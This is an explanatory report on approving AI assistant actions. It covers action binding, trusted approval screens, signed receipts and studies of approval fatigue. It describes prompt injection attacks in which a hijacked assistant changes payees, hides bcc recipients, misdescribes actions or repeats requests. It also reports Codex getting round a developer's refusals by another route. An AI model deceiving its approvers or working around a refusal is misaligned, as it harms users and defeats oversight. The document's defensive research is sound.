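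Vendors also reply that a passkey proves less. In Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents*, iProov argues that oversight requires the right person, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity. A passkey on a shared phone can't provide that record. That is a good reason to use a server match where several people share devices or where a company must later prove who approved something. For the studio owner, who has her own phone and a passkey nobody else can unlock, the extra evidence doesn't seem worth sending her face to a provider for every payment she confirms.

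### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

On 17 September 2026 iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), an open set of rules for checking that a person has approved a specific action before an assistant carries it out. The company calls it experimental and has released test data and a partial implementation. HAPS does not require a face check or any other particular proof of presence, so a bank can use passkeys and avoid the privacy problem. For the same reason, a claim of HAPS compliance doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

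Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes the protocol as binding "a provider's assertion" of presence and approval to an action. The bank therefore has to trust the provider's claim that the right person was present and saw the right screen.

In October iProov launched a hosted service that follows the specification. It works with agentgateway, an open-source gateway, and Cerbos, a product that applies access policies. When a Cerbos policy requires approval, the gateway holds the action. iProov's service shows the action to a named person, who approves it and completes a face check. The service then issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. iProov says this proves that the right person approved the action. The announcement cites no independent test of the service, and Ingenium's evaluation covered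 only the liveness technology, not the approval screen or the credential.

### Other products from 2026

Several companies announced similar products in the autumn. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* describes Knowing Consent, which shows a bank's customer the transaction and then asks for a live selfie. The request can arrive by text message, email or push notification, and the assistant can trigger it. A hijacked assistant that reads the email still can't supply the selfie without faking the customer's face. The bank should still control when requests are sent, so that it can limit repeated ones.

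Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) describes two products that match biometrics on the user's own device. Token's card has a built-in fingerprint reader and works with passkey systems, while Proof's x401 protocol uses the biometrics already on a phone or computer. Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* says Oracle plans to let companies require a biometric check by an authorised employee before sensitive operations.

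| Product | Where the match happens | What the vendor claims | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| iProov's approval service | iProov's servers | Proof that the right person approved the exact action | Liveness component only |
| Trust Stamp's Knowing Consent | Trust Stamp's system | The account holder is present at approval | None cited |
| Veriff's Presence Verification | Veriff's system | Over 98% accuracy in detecting coercion | None cited |
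| Token's TokenCore Card | The card | Logins in under two seconds | None cited |
| Proof's x401 | The user's device | First such system in production | None cited |

Other evaluations of these products may exist, but none appear in the announcements. A buyer could ask each vendor for its false-rejection rate, broken down by group, and for its results against injected video. Tsipursky proposes having an assistant present a convincing purchase, changing one of its terms after the face check, and seeing whether the system still accepts the approval. None of the announcements includes results from such a test.

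## Tying the approval to the exact action

An approval should stop working if anyone changes the action after the user has agreed to it. European law already requires this for many online payments, under a rule called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets four conditions:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
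- The payer's confirmation produces an authentication code that is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and to the payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout authentication.

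According to the European Banking Authority, the regulation does not specify how banks must identify the payee, and the account number is one option. In the studio's case, the thief changed only the account number on the printer's invoice, so a screen that showed just the printer's name would look right while the money went to the thief. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. As written, that condition would not void the code if someone swapped the amounts of two invoices in the batch.

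In another answer, the European Banking Authority says that a bank may create the code somewhere other than the payer's device, provided the amount, the payee and the displayed information stay intact throughout. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and that most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

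### Extending the rule to any action

Action binding extends dynamic linking beyond payments by making an approval valid only for the exact action the user approved. An amount and a payee are enough to describe most bank transfers, but an email has more details to approve. When the studio's assistant emails the accountant, the approval has to cover every recipient, including anyone in bcc, as well as the subject, text and attachment.

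Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) propose *SUDP*, a protocol for approving single uses of a credential, and name dynamic linking among the closest earlier approaches. But they note that payment rules assume the payer deals directly with a trusted program, such as the bank's app. When an assistant prepares the payment, the bank has most reason to distrust the software that fills in the details.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway with action binding and tested it against weaker designs. They call it Agent Step-Up (ASU) and say that none of its cryptography is new. It handles a request in six steps:

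1. Standard form: the gateway rewrites the assistant's request with every field in a fixed order and every value in a fixed format. It leaves out the assistant's explanation.
2. Hash: the gateway calculates a hash of this form, which is a short fingerprint of the text. With the common SHA-256 method, a hash is 64 characters long, a change of one digit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one.
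3. Storage: if the policy requires confirmation, the gateway stores the request and gives the assistant only a reference number.
4. Display: the gateway builds an approval screen from the stored form and sends it to the user's phone.
5. Signature: after a fingerprint, face or PIN check, the user's passkey signs a challenge that contains the hash.
6. Execution: the gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored request. It refuses if the approval has expired or if someone has already used it.

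In symbols, where F is the standard form of the request:

```
h = SHA-256(F)
c = SHA-256(label, h, reference number, random value, g)
```

The value g is the hash of a standing approval if the user grants one at the same time, and is empty otherwise. The gateway puts the fields of c into a standard form before hashing them, so that two different sets of values cannot produce the same text. It then sends c to the phone as the challenge. Anyone with the user's public key can check that she signed c, and can recalculate c to check that it belongs to this request.

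The standard form matters because software can write the same payment in several ways. "480" and "480.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents, which had the strongest approval design they tested apart from their own. Three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another programming language. The checker would then refuse a payment the user had approved, which is inconvenient but doesn't let an unauthorized payment through.

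Someone can also make a request ambiguous on purpose, so ASU rejects any field it does not recognise and allows only one amount and one currency per request. For a file, the gateway needs to include the contents in the hash or keep its own copy to send, because someone could replace the file under the same name after the approval.

### The €480 payment

Suppose first that the printer's invoice is genuine and the printer's account number ends in 3301. The gateway's standard form might look like this:

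```
action: pay
amount: 480.00
currency: EUR
to_account: [full number ending in 3301]
reference: Invoice 1047
requested_for: studio owner
expires: 14:05
```

The owner reads these details on her phone and approves at 14:02. A hijacked assistant then submits the payment again with an account number ending in 7745. The new request's hash doesn't match the one she signed, so the gateway refuses it. If the assistant sends only the reference number, the gateway carries out the stored request and pays the printer €480.

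Action binding does not help if the thief altered the invoice before the assistant read it. The request then contains 7745, so the screen shows 7745, the owner signs a hash that includes it, and the bank pays that account. The payment meets every condition of dynamic linking because the money went to the payee she agreed to. She needs some other reason to doubt the number, such as a notice that the studio has never paid this account before.

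Each approval can be used only once, which prevents a second payment on it. The gateway has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the gateway could accept both. If the gateway marks the approval as used before making the payment and the connection to the bank then fails, the owner may have to approve again, but that is a small inconvenience compared with paying €480 twice.

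Some approval screens let the user change the action as well as accept or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey that found approval steps in 15 commercial and open-source systems in production, describes several such screens. If the owner lowers the payment to €400, the gateway has to build a new standard form and have her sign its hash, so that her approval does not attach to the assistant's original figure.

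Yu and colleagues go further and make the approval unlock the credential. A vault called the custodian keeps the user's credentials encrypted. Each approval is bound to the hash of one operation and carries the key the custodian needs to decrypt the credential for that operation. A thief who copied the custodian's stored files could not use them, because the key comes from the user's device. An attacker who could read the custodian's memory during a payment could still steal the credential, unless the custodian ran on protected hardware. Yu and colleagues report that the protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, but they did not test it against attacks.

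### Approvals that cover more than one action

A standing approval has to leave some details open. ASU lets the user tick "allow similar" on the approval screen. The gateway builds the standing approval from the request on the screen and includes that approval's hash in what the user signs. Later requests may vary only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a set length. Recipients, account numbers and file locations stay fixed. The approval also has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total spent.

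A system that acts on a standing approval should not record the action as one the user has just confirmed. Gervais calls this mislabelling a quieter failure, since both ways of authorising an action can be legitimate but they leave different evidence. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes signed records with one flag for an action within limits the user set earlier and another for an action a person specifically approved. A record with the second flag must include that person's passkey signature.

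A single approval should not widen a standing one. If the owner has allowed train tickets up to €230 and then approves one at €260, the limit for the next ticket stays at €230. *Provable Authority* (2026) includes this rule in its design for organisations. It also requires the approver to have the authority to order the transaction, so an office assistant's approval cannot validate a payment that only a director may make.

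### The trusted display and its weak point

All of this protects the request the owner signed, but she has to know what she is signing. A passkey signs a challenge without showing it. The phone asks for her fingerprint, while other software displays the payment details on a page. If that page shows a payment of €480 to the printer but sends the passkey a challenge for a payment of €4,800 to someone else, her signature will be valid for the larger payment.

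*Provable Authority* describes its method as "the approver approves a digest, not a screen". This is accurate for the signature, which covers the digest, or hash. But nobody can recognise a payment from its hash, so the owner has to judge the payment by what the screen shows.

A trusted display solves part of this problem. The gateway draws the screen from the stored request and either leaves out the assistant's text or confines it to a box marked as untrusted. The user must still trust the gateway's page, because the phone cannot check it. Gervais points to Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard in which the browser, not the merchant's page, shows the payment details, and the bank checks the signed details against the payment it expects. That would catch a merchant who gave the bank one amount and the browser another. The draft covers only payments and does not protect against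 a tampered browser.

Even an honest gateway can draw a misleading screen if it copies the assistant's values without care. ASU's designers set rules to prevent this:

- The title lists every recipient or payee, including anyone who would receive a hidden copy.
- The screen marks invisible characters and shortens long blank stretches, so that nothing important slips off the bottom.
- Labels that the assistant chose appear in a separate section, where the user cannot mistake them for the gateway's own.
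- Two different requests never produce the same screen.
- The assistant's explanation stays closed until the user opens it.

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email a report to his boss. The assistant adds a hidden copy to an outside address and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. The team showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the assistant's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's screen, which named both recipients.

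### What current systems leave out

Kodathala and colleagues also examined the approval steps in ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to build and run assistants. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes had two approval mechanisms and one had none, so the number of mechanisms tested varies by property.

| Missing property | What can go wrong | What the team found |
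|---|---|---|
| Action binding | The action changes after the approval | 4 of 8 mechanisms allowed this, and a fifth did if the attacker could edit its stored data |
| Single use | One approval permits two actions | 5 mechanisms repeated the action when someone restored an earlier saved state |
| Trusted display | The user sees the assistant's wording, or cannot tell two actions apart | Nearly all left the screen to the developer |
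| Limit on requests | The assistant keeps asking until someone says yes | None of 7 mechanisms had a limit |
| Verifiable record | Nobody outside can check who approved what | None, from the team's reading of the code and documentation |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, lets a tool show the user a form. The team prepared one payment of 10 to one account and another of 10,000 to a different account, and the two forms were identical. Both payments went through once the user's side accepted. The standard already tells developers to use a different method for sensitive requests, so the fault lies in using the form for payments. OpenClaw handled the display problem better than the others. Its approval screen for computer commands reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

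A careful developer can add several of the properties missing from these defaults, but many developers will keep the defaults. Fixes can also be incomplete. An earlier report of actions changing after approval in one runtime, Agno, listed versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, and the team found the same problem in version 3.1.3.

### Comparing the designs

Kodathala and colleagues measured what each property contributes by running several approval designs on the same gateway, varying only which properties each design lacked. Simulations that followed simple rules took the place of human approvers. One compared the whole screen with what the user's task required, which is more careful than any real person would be. Another checked only the main details and missed differences at rates the team chose, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. A third approved 30%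 of requests without reading them, and a fourth accepted whatever the assistant had written.

Binding each approval to a particular action had the clearest effect. When an approval covered a whole session instead, the simulated attacker always succeeded in changing the details afterwards, reusing the approval and extending it to a new recipient. All three attacks failed every time against ASU with the approver that read the main details. The design should guarantee this, so the result mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

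The trusted display matters when the assistant lies before the approval. The team tested this with 609 pairs of a user task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office and banking tasks. The assistant claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action. The table gives the share of unauthorised actions that went through.

| Design | Approver compares the screen with the task | Approver believes the assistant's text |
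|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes the approval text | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code, not tied to an action | 54% | 54% |
| Trusted display of payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full trusted display on the assistant's computer | 3% | 54% |
| Full trusted display on a phone (ASU) | 3% | 54% |
| ASU without the assistant's explanation | 3% | 5% |

For an approver who checks the screen, the trusted display cut successful attacks from 54% to 3%. The attacks that still succeeded all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The 609 combinations come from only 26 different planted instructions, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 609 independent tests. The 95% intervals are 42% to 65% without the trusted display and 0% to 11% with it.

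Showing only the payee and amount did almost as well in the first column, but worse in a test where the assistant described its action truthfully and the simulated approver read only the main details. In that test, the short display let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full one, because the harmful part of an email may be in its text or an extra recipient.

On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, the designs with action binding completed every task and requested an average of 0.75 approvals per task. The approvers in these tests do not get bored or misread a screen, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the approvals would burden people.

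### Language models as approvers

The study tested 15 real language models as automated approvers, instead of simulations. They came from nine companies and included Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the assistant's description alone and 98% with the trusted display. Every model improved with the display, and the weakest caught 90%.

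The low figure for descriptions is partly unavoidable because, in several cases, the assistant's text gave no sign of the harm. The approvers needed different information more than better judgement. This supports Anthropic's choice, in Claude Code's auto mode, to show its reviewer the proposed action but not the assistant's explanation.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted display, and none when they saw only the description. Most of those refusals were caused by dummy text, such as "<report placeholder>", which the researchers had put in messages to avoid using real content. The trusted display showed this text, and many models reasonably refused to send a placeholder instead of a report. The models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

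The dummy text does not explain why the models caught more attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful requests. But the false refusals do point to a practical problem, because a fuller screen gives an approver more to object to, and real requests can also contain odd-looking text.

### Where the stronger design did not help

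The phone made no measurable difference. A trusted display on the assistant's own computer matched ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 comparisons that used scripted attacks. The other three differed because only ASU offered standing approvals.

The team never let the attacker change what the computer displayed, so a tie was likely. The result shows that moving an accurate approval screen to a phone adds nothing when the computer's screen is also accurate. It doesn't apply when an assistant controls the owner's browser and could alter or hide the approval window, which is the risk that justifies a separate channel. A passkey on the phone also leaves a signature that other people can check. If the studio's assistant ran on a remote server and could not change what her laptop displayed, an approval window on the laptop might be enough for many payments.

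The trusted display also gave no protection to an approver who believed the assistant's text and ignored the true details on the screen. As the table shows, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with ASU, the same as when the assistant wrote the whole screen. Removing the assistant's explanation reduced the rate to 5%. For the language models, however, the explanation made almost no difference to their decisions. The study doesn't show which pattern people would follow. Until someone tests this, leaving the explanation out is safer, though users then have to work out for themselves why the assistant proposed an unusual action.

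Repeated requests also kept working. In one test, the assistant could send up to 30 different harmful requests in a session. Without limits, a simulated approver who read only the main details always approved one. By default, ASU allows one open request per session, merges identical requests and stops accepting new ones after three refusals. With such limits, the attacker still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Binding doesn't prevent this, because each request that gets through the limits gives the approver another chance to make a mistake.

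Standing approvals helped or hurt depending on the approver. In a test where the assistant tried to extend permission for routine emails to a new recipient, standing approvals reduced the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero for the approver who read the main details. They raised it from 30% to 70% for the careless approver, because one unread approval also permitted the later emails.

Approval cannot protect against actions that do not require it. Ten $50 payments to a known payee all went through when the gateway had no limit on the total, and none of these attacks succeeded once it had one. In a simulation of growing fatigue, attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no requests for approval, 35% when the gateway requested approval for everything, and 31% when it requested approval only for amounts and new payees. Most of the 31% came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking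 of the policies changed with the team's assumptions about fatigue, so the figures cannot establish which policy is best. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and each scripted attacker used a single technique. An attacker who tried many techniques and adapted them to ASU would probably do better.

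### What the formal proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues also checked a mathematical model of ASU with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol for any number of sessions or produces an attack that shows the statement is false. In the model, the attacker controls the assistant completely. The attacker chooses every request and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message.

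Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that the gateway carries out an action only if the user approved that same action beforehand. The second result depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted details and not from the assistant's explanation | She reads "€5 to Alice" in the explanation and approves a payment of €500 to a thief |
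| Only the person holding the user's device can register her first passkey | The assistant registers a passkey of its own and approves its own requests |
| The page that asks for her signature is honest | The page shows one request and has the phone sign another |

The team removed the three assumptions one at a time, and Tamarin found the corresponding attack each time, so all three are necessary. The single-use result depends on none of them. A weaker statement, that the user's passkey signed the hash of the action, depends only on the assumption about registration. So if the user believes a false explanation or the page deceives her, the signature will still be valid and will appear to show that she agreed.

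The proof covers the model, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code, so a programming error could still break a property that Tamarin proved. The model assumes that different requests produce different screens, which the team tested in the code. It also leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing approval allows to vary. The first assumption is about how people behave, so no proof can establish it.

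### Signed receipts

ASU keeps the user's signed response as a receipt, which an auditor or a bank can check with the user's public key without trusting the gateway. A log entry that the gateway writes alone is weaker evidence, because whoever runs the gateway could have invented it. CIBA, the standard for approving a request on another device, returns an access token instead of a signed receipt. The token shows that the bank's login service recorded an approval, but it doesn't carry the user's signature over the payment details.

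*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format for receipts. The user's key signs the hash of the action, a reference to the policy, a random value, the service that should accept the approval, and the period in which the approval is valid. The receipt also contains data for checking that it belongs to a particular log and a record that the approval has been used. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, submitted the proposal as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may do, and it is not an adopted standard.

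An earlier version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), explains why a receipt can't prove single use everywhere. Services that share one list of used approvals can reject a repeat. But someone who checks a receipt offline cannot tell whether an unconnected service has already accepted the same approval. If the studio used two separate gateways, each might pay the printer €480 on the same signature. Naming a single gateway in the signed data prevents this, provided the other gateway checks the name.

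A hash cannot be turned back into the action, so the gateway has to keep the standard form along with the receipt. Otherwise an investigator could confirm that the owner signed something but not find out what. These records are as sensitive as the gateway's logs, and Gervais recommends limiting who can read them and how long the gateway keeps them.

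## How people respond to approval requests

When the request to pay €480 appears on the studio owner's phone, she has to notice that it needs a decision, understand what will happen if she approves, compare that with what she asked the assistant to do, and refuse if the two differ.

| Step | How it can fail with the €480 payment |
|---|---|
| Notice | She approves during a phone call, as she would dismiss any other notification |
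| Understand | She takes "new payee" to mean that the bank has checked the payee |
| Compare | She reads the account number but doesn't check it against the printer's old one |
| Refuse | She suspects something is wrong but approves the fifth request to make them stop |

Researchers have measured failures at each of these steps, though mostly in settings other than phone approvals of an assistant's actions.

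### Noticing that something is wrong

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites older research that found habituation to security warnings on computers. Approval fatigue is habituation to approval requests.

Users also get used to software that misbehaves. In an online experiment for *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), researchers altered an on-screen value at the confirmation step. Between 90% and 96% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the version. None of the participants who described a change on the screen connected it with an attack.

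Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when their own assistant is deceiving them. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking transport, without telling them the study was about security. The researchers had compromised the assistant in every task. In one, hidden text in a CV changed the candidates' ranking, and in another, a tampered tool inflated a competitor's price. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output.

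| Warning shown | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the task when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The 8.6% noticing rate in Li and colleagues' summary applies only to people who saw the weakest warning. It also overstates how many noticed, because the study counted "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. People who saw the alerts noticed more often, but three-quarters of them still reported nothing odd. A real gateway would probably do worse, because it would also interrupt people over harmless output and they would learn to ignore it.

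The alerts helped most when participants could easily check the output. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. It rose less for a travel booking (7.9% to 15%) and for email (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. That is plausible, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. In the email task, the assistant leaked private information and then deleted the message, which left participants little to check.

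Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the alert group had 60 members, about 20 of them did each task, so the 50% for web search represents only about ten people.

This study is about deception in general. Its participants didn't approve payments on a phone or have a trusted display to compare with the assistant's account. The low rates therefore describe people who rely on what the assistant shows them. They are a good reason to give the studio owner a screen that the gateway builds, but they don't measure how well she would use it.

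### Understanding what approval will do

Even an attentive user may be unable to tell what she is approving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding assistants mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Approval prompts that gave the user too little information were part of the cause in 31 of the reports.

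In one example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt contains a chain of shell commands that few people could read at a glance. It also includes an option to stop asking about the editing command, which would allow many other edits too. A short command can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

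A payment is easier to understand than a shell command, but people misread payment warnings as well. Heise's *Digital payment transactions* describes a German consumer survey in which only 16% of scam victims recognised the scam after a warning message. That figure understates how well warnings work, because it leaves out people who heeded a warning in time and so never became victims. But many consumers took the warnings as confirmation that they were doing the right thing. Li and colleagues also found this misreading. One participant who had missed the attack said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

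The wording of the prompt can reduce this risk. A user could take "New payee: please confirm" to mean that the bank has looked into the payee. That interpretation is less likely if the prompt reads "You have never paid this account, and we have not checked who owns it."

### Comparing the details

For about two decades, banks have relied on customers to check transaction details. In a common design, the bank sends a text message with the account number, the amount and a code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people do this. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarises the results. Attacks that changed half the digits of the account number succeeded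 21% of the time, while those that changed only one digit in eight succeeded 61% of the time.

Thieves usually can't choose their account numbers, so a one-digit difference is harder to arrange outside a laboratory. But modern international account numbers are longer, and two accounts at the same bank can share many digits.

The studio owner also has a harder task than the participants, who only had to compare the message with the payment they had meant to make. She never typed an account number, and the one on the altered invoice will match the one on her phone, so she would have to find an older invoice or remember the printer's real account number.

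Alzomai and colleagues argue that software should compare the payment on the computer screen with the text message. In their design, the customer photographs the payment on the screen, and the phone reads the photo and makes the comparison. In a trial, 12 people took 60 photos, and the phone read 49 of them correctly. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes a later system that also uses a second device to supervise the computer. In a preliminary study, participants filling in online banking forms caught 51 of 56 simulated attacks on their entries. When the tampering affected a field they were not working on, the application pointed it out, and all of them corrected it.

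The task and the attacks differed from those of 2008, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Still, both designs suggest that the gateway could help by comparing the new account number with the one used for earlier payments to the printer. The approval screen can then show the result, such as "Different from the account you paid in March," so that the owner has to judge one sentence instead of two rows of digits.

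These experiments are old, and there seems to be no replication from 2024 to 2026 with the approval screens that banks use now. Kiakolaie's (2024) bachelor's thesis at the Freie Universität Berlin addressed a related problem, but it evaluated a new confirmation method, meant to help users detect overlay attacks, in which malicious software draws a false screen over the real one. Without recent data, Kodathala and colleagues had to choose how often the approvers in their simulation would miss a difference.

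### Refusing, more than once

The most direct evidence on refusal comes from Anthropic's study, in which 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Some of them probably didn't understand the command.

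Anthropic's figures from normal use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but someone who read every prompt carefully might do the same, because most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. People may engage with plans because they describe the job in terms users care about, but users may also reject a safe plan simply because they want something different.

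An attacker can pressure someone into approving a request by repeating it. In September 2022, Uber disclosed that an attacker with a contractor's stolen password had repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

Repeating a false request raises the chance that a user will eventually accept it. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of accepting any one false request. If her answers are independent, she has a 79% chance of accepting at least one of 30, but a 14% chance if the system stops after three. In practice the answers won't be independent, because someone whose phone has buzzed 20 times at night is probably more likely to give in.

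Four countermeasures are common, and each works differently when the requests come from an assistant:

- With number matching, the login page shows a number that the user has to type into her phone. A stranger's login attempt shows the number on the stranger's screen, so she can't approve it by reflex. The stranger would have to contact her and talk her into typing it. It helps much less against a hijacked assistant that can display the right number.
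- A rate limit caps the number of requests in an hour or a day. It stops a flood, but an attacker who sends a few requests first may use up the allowance and delay a genuine one.
- Merging duplicates turns 20 copies of one request into a single prompt. The requests have to be identical in every detail, or the owner could approve one payment and release another.
- Locking after denials stops new requests once she has refused several. An attacker could trigger the lock on purpose to block her real payments, so she needs a way to lift it that the assistant can't use.

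The simulated attacker in tests by Kodathala and colleagues still succeeded about half the time against the last three combined, because limits don't make the user better at judging each request.

A refusal can also fail to stop the assistant. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Assistants often look for another way after a refusal, which can be useful, for example if the new way avoids a sensitive file. But most prompts have only one button for both "don't use this command" and "don't do this at all". The studio owner would need the second. If she refuses to pay the new account, the gateway should also block an attempt to pay the same account in two halves.

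### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
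| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writing, deletion and extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

People probably overstate how careful they are in a survey like this. The researchers also recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views. The interviews explain some of the answers. One developer said that the tool stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

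Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that a system should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This complicates the idea, described earlier, of offering the user a standing rule after she has approved the same recipient several times. The gateway could still offer the rule, but it should present it as a new decision with its own limits, when she isn't busy with something else.

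A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a good policy would send the studio owner only a few, so she should be less worn down. Her prompts are also easier to understand, because she knows what a payment to a printer is. But she can't recall a bank transfer the way developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Technical knowledge may make little difference. In the study by Li and colleagues, people with coding expertise noticed slightly fewer deceptions than the others (with the disclaimer, 6.8% against 9.6%).

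The two groups may also start from different levels of caution. In the survey, 58.9% of the developers said they would never let an assistant see their email or other personal information. The studio owner has already given her assistant this access because it can't do her errand otherwise.

### What the prompts cost in time

In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) analysed nine months of login records for 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of them students, who entered a password and then approved a notification from Duo, a widely used login service. Excluding the slowest 5% of cases, approval took 7.82 seconds on average, and the median was 6.67 seconds. Logins failed 4.35% of the time because the user did not complete the Duo step. Most of the 57 users surveyed found the system easy but annoying.

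A login prompt has no amount or account number to read, so 8 seconds is a low estimate for a payment request. The table also uses the 20 seconds assumed earlier for a request that the owner reads. The request counts are invented.

| What needs approval | Requests a day | At 8 seconds each | At 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk actions only | 3 | 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| Every change to a file, message or account | 30 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
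| Every action, including reading | 150 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

At €30 an hour and 220 working days a year, the careful version costs €110 a year under the first policy and €5,500 under the last, which is probably more than the assistant saves her. If requests failed as often as the Duo logins, she would also repeat about one every eight days under the first policy and six or seven a day under the last.

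These figures leave out the time she needs to get back to what she was doing. They also depend on her reading each request for 20 seconds, however many arrive. With 150 a day, she would more likely start approving requests without reading them, and so miss errors instead of losing time.

### Which remedies help

Sending fewer requests saves the most time and should slow the decline in attention, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Anthropic found that testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The remaining requests also have to be easier to judge.

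A delay before approval, such as an "approve" button that doesn't work for five seconds, takes little time if requests are rare. It adds 15 seconds a day for three requests and more than 12 minutes for 150. It may prevent some reflexive taps, but it gives the owner no new information, and she could look at a wrong account number for the full five seconds without noticing the error. The alert that Li and colleagues tested combined an interruption with a warning, so their results don't show whether a delay alone helps. A delay after approval may be more useful. If the gateway holds an email for ten minutes and shows a "cancel" button, she has time to realise that she attached the wrong workbook.

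Showing the consequences of an action more clearly can help users understand what they are approving. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether the user can undo the action, and how. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the assistant run commands, lists what they changed, and holds every file change until the user accepts it. It interrupts the user only when the assistant tries to reach a protected file.

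On 112 routine tasks, assistants succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they needed less input from the user with it. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the assistant found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the assistant took the harmful changes for part of the job, so they stayed on hold for the user to reject, and a tired user could still accept them. The method also doesn't work for anything that leaves the computer, such as a payment or a leaked password.

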